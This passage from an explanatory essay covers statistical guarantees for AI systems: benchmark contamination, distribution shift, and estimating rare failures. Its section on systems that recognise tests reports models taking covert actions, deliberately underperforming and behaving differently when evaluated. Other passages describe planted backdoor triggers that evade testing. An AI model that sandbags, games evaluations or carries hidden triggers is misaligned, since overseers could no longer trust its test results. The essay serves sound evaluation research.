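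The size of the base model mattered much less than the length of the adaptation. Rounding to 2 bits gave the best certificates on the two small benchmarks, while 4 bits was usually better on the large ones. On large benchmarks, extra bits widen the margin less and rounding errors matter more. Lamb and colleagues also certified the judges' stated probabilities, using the average squared difference between probability and verdict. This is useful when a developer blocks a response only if the stated probability of harm exceeds a chosen threshold.

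Each certificate covers one source of prompts and responses. The BeaverTails certificate, for example, covers answers from the model Alpaca-7B, so a developer who wants to monitor a different model needs new labelled examples.

### When to hold data out

The judges with the tightest certificates are less accurate. On every benchmark, ordinary LoRA made fewer test errors than LoRA-GT, often by a wide margin, so a developer who chose a judge by its certificate would usually deploy a worse one.

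A held-out test can provide a guarantee for the more accurate judge. On Egida, the certificate for the smallest Qwen3Guard model trained with LoRA-GT bounds its error at 36.7%. The same model trained with ordinary LoRA erred on 8.7% of the 196 test examples. Lamb and colleagues selected that result from six LoRA settings by test score, and specifying which setting they chose takes 2.6 bits. Including them, the exact bound on the model's true error is about 15%. Adding the 196 examples to the training set instead would tighten the LoRA-GT certificate only slightly.

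The worked example with 10,000 examples leads to the same conclusion. If the team trains the judge on 9,000 of them and it errs on 10% of the other 1,000, the exact bound on its error rate is 11.7%, compared with 14% for the 91-bit certificate. Holding out 250 gives 13.7% at the same observed error rate. The certificate is better only if losing 250 training examples would noticeably harm the judge, or if the team can't spare that many.

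Lamb and colleagues compared the certificates with held-out tests, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples. The certificates were tighter when the held-out part was very small, by up to 27 points on Egida. Held-out tests became tighter when about 10% of the examples were held out on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two never differed by more than 3 points.

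They argue that certificates have another advantage, because a held-out score cannot show which features of a model helped it to generalise. A judge with a thousand-bit adaptation and one with a million-bit adaptation get the same held-out bound if they make the same number of errors on the same test set. This limitation matters to a researcher who wants to explain why training works, but a developer who needs a guarantee for one judge only has to know how often it errs, and a modest set of fresh labels usually gives a tighter bound on that than a certificate does.

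## Contaminated and unrepresentative examples

A modest set of fresh labels gives a good guarantee for a safety judge only if two conditions hold, and every other bound depends on them too. First, whatever turns a description into a system, such as a programming language, a referee or a frozen base model, must be independent of the examples. Second, the examples must be drawn independently from the cases the system will be used on. The score doesn't show whether either condition holds.

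### A decoder that already holds the answers

A decoder D produces a system D(σ) from a description σ. The upper bound of (1 − ε)^m on a bad system's chance of a perfect score applies to D(σ) only if D does not depend on the examples.

*Contamination* means that test examples, or information about them, reached the system or the decoder by a route that the bound doesn't count. The decoder then varies with the sample S, so we should write it as D_S. The union bound now needs

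Pr( D_S(σ) is bad and makes no errors on S )

If D_S has stored the answers and σ is the instruction to recite them, this probability can be 1 for any number of examples. The sum over all descriptions is then no longer below δ, so the proof fails.

Suppose a language model memorised the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions during training. A two-token prompt telling it to recall them takes about 31 bits, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.25% on the model's true error. On new questions, the model may do no better than guessing, with an error of 50%.

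In principle, we could add the bits needed to specify the decoder, as we would for a language chosen after the draw. But nobody knows how many bits a pretrained model would add, and the model's size doesn't give a useful upper limit, since just 625 16-bit weights can store 10,000 yes-or-no answers.

A limit on the number of leaked examples is more useful. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites the Llama 2 report's finding that over 16% of the samples in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, were contaminated. Suppose a model gets 30% of such a test wrong and 16% of the questions leaked. In the worst case, it got every leaked question right, so all its errors fall on the other 84%, and its error rate there is 30/84, or about 36%. A tester can use that error rate and the number of unleaked questions in a bound, provided that the leaked questions were no easier or harder than the rest.

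### Base models, referees and reproducers

The decoder may already contain a lot of information about the subject. Lamb and colleagues stress that their base models must be independent of the particular examples, but not of the distribution the examples come from. A safety judge trained on thousands of other harmful prompts is therefore a legitimate starting point. They say only that they are "not aware" of their benchmarks being part of the base models' training data, and they describe these benchmarks as standard evaluation sets for such models. If developers chose between versions of the base models by their scores on the same examples, information about those examples reached the decoder even if none of them were in the training data.

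Whether a system is independent of the test examples can depend on when it was developed. The earlier counts of 426 and 729 bits for ResNet-152 differ because the shorter one assumes that the referee already knows AlexNet, the network that won ImageNet's 2012 contest. The shorter count is valid only if the 2012 examples had no influence on AlexNet. Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that AlexNet's designers developed it on the 2010 data and that their paper was due before the 2012 contest began.

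AI agents make this harder to check. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that its agents relied on memorised validation examples. The explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when the prompts became very short. In one language-modelling task, a prompt of 16 tokens was enough but 8 were too few.

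These observations make it unlikely that the agent recalled a complete solution, but it might have remembered only which techniques had worked and still needed many rounds and a detailed prompt to combine them well. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with data collected after the model's training ended.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from 12 public code repositories. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fault was repaired, and it passes if its own repair satisfies tests it can't see. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark because models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and because many of the tests reject correct solutions, which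 lowers them.

To test whether models had already seen the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns per problem, adjusting its approach as it went. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID number alone. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

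A separate audit found the faulty tests by examining 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem statement never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were a hard subset. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. This is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, given on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If a model with no inside knowledge failed all 82 and solved everything else, it would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

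The faulty tests also helped reveal the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the software release that introduced it. Some of the other passes may have been lucky guesses, but a model trained on the original fix has a clear advantage on such tasks.

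OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of these have tests so weak that incomplete repairs pass. Engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1%. The best model scored 80.3%, about ten points more than it could have scored by passing only the sound tasks, and weak tests could account for much of that difference.

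### How much exposure raises a score

Measuring how exposure affects a score requires a comparison with the same model, or a very similar one, that has not seen the examples. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) made this comparison with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task has four options, and the right one can be identified only from a private record that can't be worked out from the task. Singh trained one copy of a model on the records for half the tasks and another copy on the records for the other half, so for each task one copy had seen its record and the other had not.

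Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models and two programming languages. The average gain barely changed when Singh reworded the tasks, falling from 6.33 points to 6.28. It fell to 4.05 when Singh also changed the names and structure of the data. The sizes of these gains depend on Singh's training settings and are weak evidence of how inflated any real benchmark is. The reworded tasks also rely on the same private record, which may make the effect more persistent than it would be for ordinary questions.

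*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) analysed 74 models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. It measured the gap between each model's scores on the original questions and on paraphrases, and compared it with the gap for a clean version of the same model. Training on the test set widened this gap by 18.7 points on average, and a single pass through the test set widened it by 6.2. Among 47 public models, ranking by paraphrased instead of original questions moved no model by more than three places.

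This is reassuring if the only question is which of these older models is best. But a guarantee depends on the score itself, so if every model's score is too high, all the guarantees can be false even when the ranking is right. The paraphrase comparison also misses any gain that survives rewording. In Singh's experiment it would have found an average of 0.05 points out of 6.33. In Xiao and Cheng's own data, models trained on the paraphrases looked clean until the researchers compared their scores with those on newly written questions and found a 33-point difference. Ranking the public models by the newly written questions still gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.972.

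### Keeping the examples clean

Filtering the training data for exact copies of test questions doesn't eliminate contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions among the ways test questions reach a model, often in different words.

Rewriting test questions takes little effort, but it is hard to tell whether it has removed the effect of contamination. Suppose a contaminated model scores 90% on the original test and 75% on an equally hard rewritten one. If the model would have scored 60% without any exposure to the questions, half of the inflation in its score remains. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter standard than a drop in score, under which training on the original questions must not change whether the model can answer each rewritten one.

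Examples created after a model's training ended can't have influenced its weights, but they can be adapted from older material whose answers the model has seen. A model with internet access may also be able to look up the answers. Epoch AI prevents such lookups on SWE-bench Verified by cutting off the network and deleting the part of each repository's history that contains the repair. The examples also stop being new for the next model. Replacing them regularly helps, but Arora and Zhang warn that a new test set can differ systematically from the old one, as happened in the ImageNet replications, and that no new test set is possible for one-time events.

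Private test sets stay out of public training data for longer than public ones. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, and a developer that keeps them can write its own answers to train on. Every reported score also reveals some information about the set. The most reliable method is still the original one, in which the developer deposits a copy of the finished system before anyone creates or draws the examples.

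### Questions that share a source

A test may contain 3,000 questions but only 300 documents, with ten questions about each. If a system misreads a document, it may get all ten wrong. When each group has g questions and the errors within a group have correlation ρ, the average score varies about as much as it would with

m / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent questions. This is the *effective sample size*. With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 questions are worth about 545. With ρ = 1, they are worth only 300.

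The formula cannot be used when a system makes no errors, because ρ cannot be estimated from a sample without errors. A simple alternative is to pick one question at random from each document and apply the exact test-set bound to those 300 questions. If the system makes no errors, the bound puts its true error at no more than 1%, instead of the 0.1% obtained by treating all 3,000 questions as independent.

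What counts as a group depends on the guarantee we want. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories, so for a claim about repairs in new repositories they count as at most 12 independent draws. If a system solved one randomly chosen problem from each repository, the upper bound on its error rate would be 22%, assuming the repositories are themselves a random sample.

### Wrong verdicts

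A system's answer can be wrong only if it disagrees with the recorded verdict or the verdict itself is wrong. Therefore

true error ≤ rate of disagreement with the verdicts + rate of wrong verdicts

Suppose a system disagrees with the recorded verdict on 30 of 3,000 examples, which gives an upper bound of 1.35% on its disagreement rate. Experts then recheck 300 randomly chosen examples and find six wrong verdicts, which gives an exact upper bound of 3.9% on the rate of wrong verdicts. Together, the two bounds limit the system's true error rate to at most about 5.3%, with at least 90% confidence. Most of that 5.3% comes from the bound on wrong verdicts, so checking more verdicts would improve the guarantee more than testing the system further.

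The recheck has to include examples that the system passed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed. That is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it could reveal little about tests that accept incorrect work, which a buyer has more reason to worry about.

### When deployment differs from testing

Let P be the distribution of the test examples and Q the distribution of the examples the system receives in use. A given system errs on a fixed set of cases, and only the frequency of those cases changes between P and Q.

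The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of cases. The system's errors are one such set, so

error under Q ≤ error under P + total variation distance

The 1,000-bit system had an error bound of 0.7%. If 95% of its work in deployment resembles the test examples and 5% is of some new kind, the distance is at most 5%, so its error in deployment is at most 5.7%.

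A different correction works better when deployment contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions. If no case is more than B times as likely under Q as under P, then

error under Q ≤ B × error under P

Suppose 10% of the test emails are in German and all the deployment emails are. Then B = 10, and the bound rises from 0.7% to 7%. The system can be this bad, since all its test errors may have been on German emails. Adding the total variation distance, which is 90% here, would give a vacuous bound. To keep the bound at 0.7%, the tester would need about ten times as many error-free examples.

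If some deployment cases never occur in testing, no finite B exists. When such cases make up at most a fraction γ of deployment and the ratio holds for the rest, the bound becomes B × (error under P) + γ. With B = 10 and γ = 2%, the system's error is at most 9%.

P and Q can come to differ even if the system doesn't change. For instance, an update to a chatbot or its system prompt invalidates Lamb and colleagues' certificate for the judge that monitors it. Because the judge is already fixed by then, the ordinary test-set bound applies to a new labelled sample, without a description-length term.

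### Estimating the change without new labels

Both corrections require information about Q that a tester may not have. Total variation distance is also very hard to estimate for rich inputs such as images. Two samples of photographs will share no pictures even if they come from the same distribution, so the samples alone don't show whether the distributions overlap.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced the total variation distance with one that considers only the sets on which two systems in the class disagree. For every system h in the class,

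error under Q ≤ error under P + Δ + λ

Here Δ is the largest change from P to Q in how often any two systems in the class disagree. The term λ is the smallest sum of error under P and error under Q that any single system achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the system that achieves λ. Under Q, h can err only if h* errs or the two disagree. They disagree at most Δ more often under Q than under P, and under P they can disagree only if at least one of them errs. Adding these up gives the bound.

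Estimating λ requires correct answers from deployment, and a tester who had enough of those could test the system on them. Estimating Δ requires only unlabelled inputs, but the estimate is uninformative when the class is rich. If pairs of systems can disagree on any subset of the combined samples, some pair will disagree on every deployment input and on no test input, so the estimate of Δ will be 100% even when P and Q are identical. A small class avoids this problem but may contain no system that does well under both distributions, which makes λ large.

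### Learning that continues during use

Uniform bounds assume that training examples and the cases met in use come from the same distribution. *Online learning* drops this assumption. Cases arrive one at a time, and an opponent may choose them to cause mistakes. The learner sees the right answer after each prediction.

Suppose one of 2^k listed systems is always right, and the learner follows the majority of the systems that haven't yet made a mistake. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining systems drop out, so the learner makes at most k mistakes in total. With k = 1,000, it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even over a billion cases. But the bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so one of them could be on the decision that matters most.

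In *active learning*, the learner instead asks for answers to inputs on which the remaining systems disagree. If each question eliminates half of them, k questions are enough to find the right one. But a rich language contains systems that differ from the right one on just one input, and ruling out each may take a separate question. A cautious learner can answer only when all the remaining systems agree and otherwise ask a person. It never errs if the right system is on the list, but it may have to ask up to 2^k − 1 times.

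Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a similar bound for neural networks. His learner starts with a uniform distribution over weight settings, averages their predictions, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule after each answer. If the loss is the number of bits needed to encode each answer, then for any reference network w* and any tolerance ε,

expected total loss over N cases ≤ expected total loss of w* + C + Nε

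C is the number of bits needed to specify w* closely enough to match its predictions to within ε. It equals −log₂ of the fraction of weight settings that match them this closely. The inputs can come from anywhere and change at any time. If C is a million bits, the extra loss over 100 million cases is only 0.01 bits per case, plus ε.

The drawback is that the matching networks must agree with w* on every input that might ever occur, whereas under independent draws they only need to do well on average. This can make C enormous, and Bushnaq lists estimating it in practice as an open problem. His bound applies only to a learner that keeps updating after every answer, so it gives no guarantee for a network that stops learning when it goes into use. Like the other online bounds, it allows the extra loss to occur all at once, for example just after the inputs change.

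### Systems that recognise tests

The test and deployment distributions can look almost identical to a tester and still differ in a way that the system detects. Suppose a spam filter works perfectly on emails that have passed through the testers' server and lets all other emails through. Every test email carries the server's mark and no deployment email does, so the total variation distance is 100% and no finite B exists.

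A short description doesn't help here. A rule for detecting the mark may take only a few dozen bits, and the bound on the filter's error under P is correct. The same is true of a filter that was finished before the test and never influenced by the examples.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained o3 to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduces covert actions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

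Suppose a system recognises a fraction a of the test cases and behaves perfectly on those, and the cases it fails to recognise resemble deployment. Its error rate in deployment is then its observed error rate divided by 1 − a. An observed rate of 0.4% would correspond to 4% in deployment if the system recognised 90% of the tests, and to 40% if it recognised 99%. These values of a are illustrative. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect way to estimate the true value, because the model can respond to a cue without mentioning it.

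Drawing the test cases from real use, with nothing to set them apart, would remove the cue. But a developer can't do this before release, and may not be willing to do it at all for actions where a mistake would cause serious harm.

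## Rare and hidden failures

If a tester has ruled out contamination, wrong verdicts and unrepresentative examples, the bound holds, but it limits only the average frequency of errors. It doesn't show where the errors occur or how serious they are.

A program that recommends drug doses might err for one patient in 10,000. The errors might occur at random or for every patient with one rare kidney disease, and the wrong doses might be 1% too low or lethal. The true error is the same in all these cases, so any bound on it is the same too.

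### Three tests for every use

Rearranging the zero-error bound gives the number of faultless tests needed to certify a failure rate of ε:

m = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A finished system must pass about 3 million fresh tests before we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a million. If the examples influenced the design, it must pass about 66 million for 91 bits of tailoring, as in the safety judge's adaptation, and about 696 million for 1,000 bits.

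Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The last column of the table shows the average number of failures a certificate still permits at one billion uses a day.

| Certified failure rate | Fresh tests | Tests with 91 bits | Tests with 1,000 bits | Failures permitted each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
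| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 66,000 | 696,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 66 million | 696 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 66 billion | 696 billion | 1 |

Certifying an average of at most one failure a day therefore takes three faultless tests for every daily use, and certifying a 95% chance of no failures in a day takes about 58.

The system may be much more reliable than its certificate guarantees, but the test can't show whether it is. A system that fails once in ten million cases has a 74% chance of passing all 3 million tests, and it would still fail about 100 times a day if it were used a billion times a day.

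A language model can easily produce 3 million outputs, but if an expert needs five minutes to judge each one, judging them all takes 250,000 hours. An automatic judge is faster, but its mistakes add to the bound. Showing by random checks that it passes fewer than one bad output in a million would itself take 3 million expert verdicts.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Safety engineers faced this limit decades ago. Some critical aircraft systems must fail less than once per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this requirement as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

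Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

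Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. The observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. An observer who already believes the system is reliable needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief, which needs its own evidence.

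Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the trend in the failure rate can also take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one program, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter on average, so the extrapolated rate reached the required level after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

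Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote, but this relies on the versions failing independently. If they did, and each failed once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, so a few million tests of each version would support a claim about a far rarer event. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, partly because inputs that are difficult for one team's program tend to be difficult for the others. Butler and Finelli add that checking for independence at such low failure rates takes at least as much testing as certifying the whole system directly.

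Testing can work for a system that acts rarely and is quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing would take only 1.3 years. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) also argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back after 20 years and observe that cheap computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. They also deny ever proposing a fixed numerical limit, since what testing can show depends on the system and the budget.

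### When an opponent chooses the inputs

An average-case guarantee assumes that chance selects the inputs. Suppose a filter for abusive messages fails on one message in a million. Someone who tries messages at random will need about a million attempts to find one that gets through, though a directed search may find one much sooner. They can then send that message as often as they like, and the filter will fail every time. The sender has made one kind of case a million times as common in use as in testing, so the correction for changed distributions raises the bound from one in a million to 100%.

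A *worst-case* guarantee rules out failure on every input in a specified set. No random sample can establish this for a large set, because the inputs that cause failures can be arbitrarily rare.

A short description doesn't rule out such failures either. Suppose someone adds a rule to the 1,000-bit system that makes it give the wrong answer whenever the input begins with a certain 64-bit code. The rule might take 100 bits to describe, including 64 for the code. If the system still makes no errors on 100,000 examples, the bound on its error rate rises only from 0.70% to 0.77%. Only about one random input in 18 quintillion begins with the code, so no feasible sample would include one. Each extra bit in the code adds one bit to the description and halves the frequency of the failures. The bound remains true because these failures add almost nothing to the average error rate.

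Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant faults in it that no efficient testing will detect.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

Testers who know which cases are dangerous can sample those cases directly. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns a dangerous subject, and the system correctly handles all 30,000 dangerous requests that testers draw at random. At 95% confidence, it fails on at most one dangerous request in 10,000, so these failures make up at most one in 100 million of all requests. Testers sampling from all requests would need to draw about 300 million to find as many dangerous ones.

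This calculation assumes that the tester knows how common dangerous requests are and can sample them without bias. It does not cover failures on requests that nobody thought to call dangerous.

*Importance sampling* extends the idea to any change in the sampling distribution. The tester draws cases x from a distribution Q that produces more failures than the real distribution P, then gives each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x) and each success a weight of zero. The average weight over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under P, as long as Q can produce every failure that P can.

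In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this to a language model's answers to a given query. They adjust the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that resembles the original but produces harmful answers more often, then sample from the unsafe version and reweight the results. For example, if a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the original and one in 100 under the unsafe version, it gets a weight of 1/10,000. A thousand samples contain it about ten times, so the weighted average is correctly about one in a million.

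The estimate can still be far too low. Suppose the original also gives a second harmful answer with a probability of one in 100,000, but the unsafe version gives it only once in a million samples. A thousand samples from the unsafe version will almost certainly miss it. The estimate then stays near one in a million, although the true rate is 11 times as high, and nothing in the sample reveals the problem. The method therefore assumes that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. This assumption would be false if the original had a planted trigger that the altered activations don't set off.

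Other search methods can reach still rarer outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses techniques from statistical physics to sample rare completions and reports a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling. But such methods can only count the dangerous outputs they reach.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A model may refuse a dangerous request in a test and still have a small probability of complying if asked again. Jones and colleagues use this probability, which a simple count of failures leaves out. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise along a predictable curve.

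Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^(−6) and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^(−4). Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that each further factor of ten does the same. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test.

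They tested this on several versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all their settings for the riskiest query, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A 95% bound is too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts can't replace a certificate, though they are useful as warnings.

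The method assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, with the same kinds of queries and with attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. A planted trigger may produce no near misses. If the elicitation probability is practically zero without the code and 100% with it, the ten highest values in a test without the code contain no sign of the trigger.

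### Calculating failure rates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is trying to estimate the probability of rare failures by analysing how a network works internally. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared such methods with importance sampling on small language models. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

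The slides *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* describe one of the internal methods. A language model gives every possible next token a score and, in this setting, outputs the token with the highest score. The method collects the scores from n inputs and splits each set of scores into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how often the rare token would score highest. 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. Like the voting programs, the method works only if the two parts vary independently or nearly independently.

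The Center's more recent work avoids running inputs through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a fixed function to each number. The inputs are drawn from a known bell curve. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes the averages and correlations of the numbers passing through it, along with some measures of how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

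In one experiment, the algorithm estimated how often an output of a network 256 units wide would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for probabilities well below one in 5,695. The algorithm's error was under 30% even for probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about two in a million.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. The advantage also shrank with depth, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular complex patterns important, and that the current algorithm doesn't track them. A hidden trigger could depend on such a pattern.

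The Alignment Research Center hopes to find these patterns by watching the network throughout training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a reason for starting so early. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient way of reading its code reveals more than running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. A buyer who receives only the finished weights would therefore need the developer to provide a record of training. The essay says the Center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using such patterns to improve estimates.

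Even a successful estimate would rest on different assumptions from a test-set bound. It needs a mathematical definition of failure and a model of the inputs. It also treats certain quantities as uncorrelated unless the analysis finds a reason they aren't. The published accuracy results are averages over random networks, so they give no confidence level for a particular trained network.

### Proofs about small parts

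A formal proof can cover every input, including those no sample would contain, but only if someone states the property precisely. No one can do that for "never gives harmful advice". It can be done for a small program that releases payments, where the property might be "never pays out more than $100 without a person's approval", whatever the larger system requests.

Such a proof supports a different kind of claim than a low failure rate does. If an assessor is 99% sure that the proof is correct and applies to the program as it actually runs, the probability that the limit ever fails is at most 1%, however many payments the program handles. A system that fails on average once in a million uses is almost certain to fail at least once in ten million. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping the two kinds of claim separate.

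The 99% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that proofs can contain mistakes, and that a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For instance, the payment program might treat a forged approval as genuine. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

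### Limiting what an error can cost

Butler and Finelli saw only two ways out for life-critical software, lowering the requirements or giving up on measuring reliability, and they found neither very appealing. Lower requirements are easier to defend if no single error can do much harm. If an error costs at most C, then

average cost per use ≤ ε × C

Suppose a company can accept an average loss of one cent per payment. If a single error could cost $10 million, the error rate must be below one in a billion, and showing that takes about 3 billion tests without an error. If the payment program limits each loss to $100, an error rate of one in 10,000 is enough, and showing that takes about 30,000 tests. The number of tests needed is proportional to the largest possible loss.

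The calculation assumes that the limit holds for every error, so the part that enforces it needs much stronger assurance than the rest of the system. It also assumes that only the average loss matters. A fault that affects a million customers in one afternoon could bankrupt the company that day, even if the average loss per payment over many years is still a cent. Some harms, such as a death, cannot be made up for by any later gain.

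Limiting the size of each error doesn't limit the total loss if an opponent can repeat the error. Someone who finds a way to steal $100 and uses it a million times takes $100 million, so the payment program also needs a limit on the total it releases each day.
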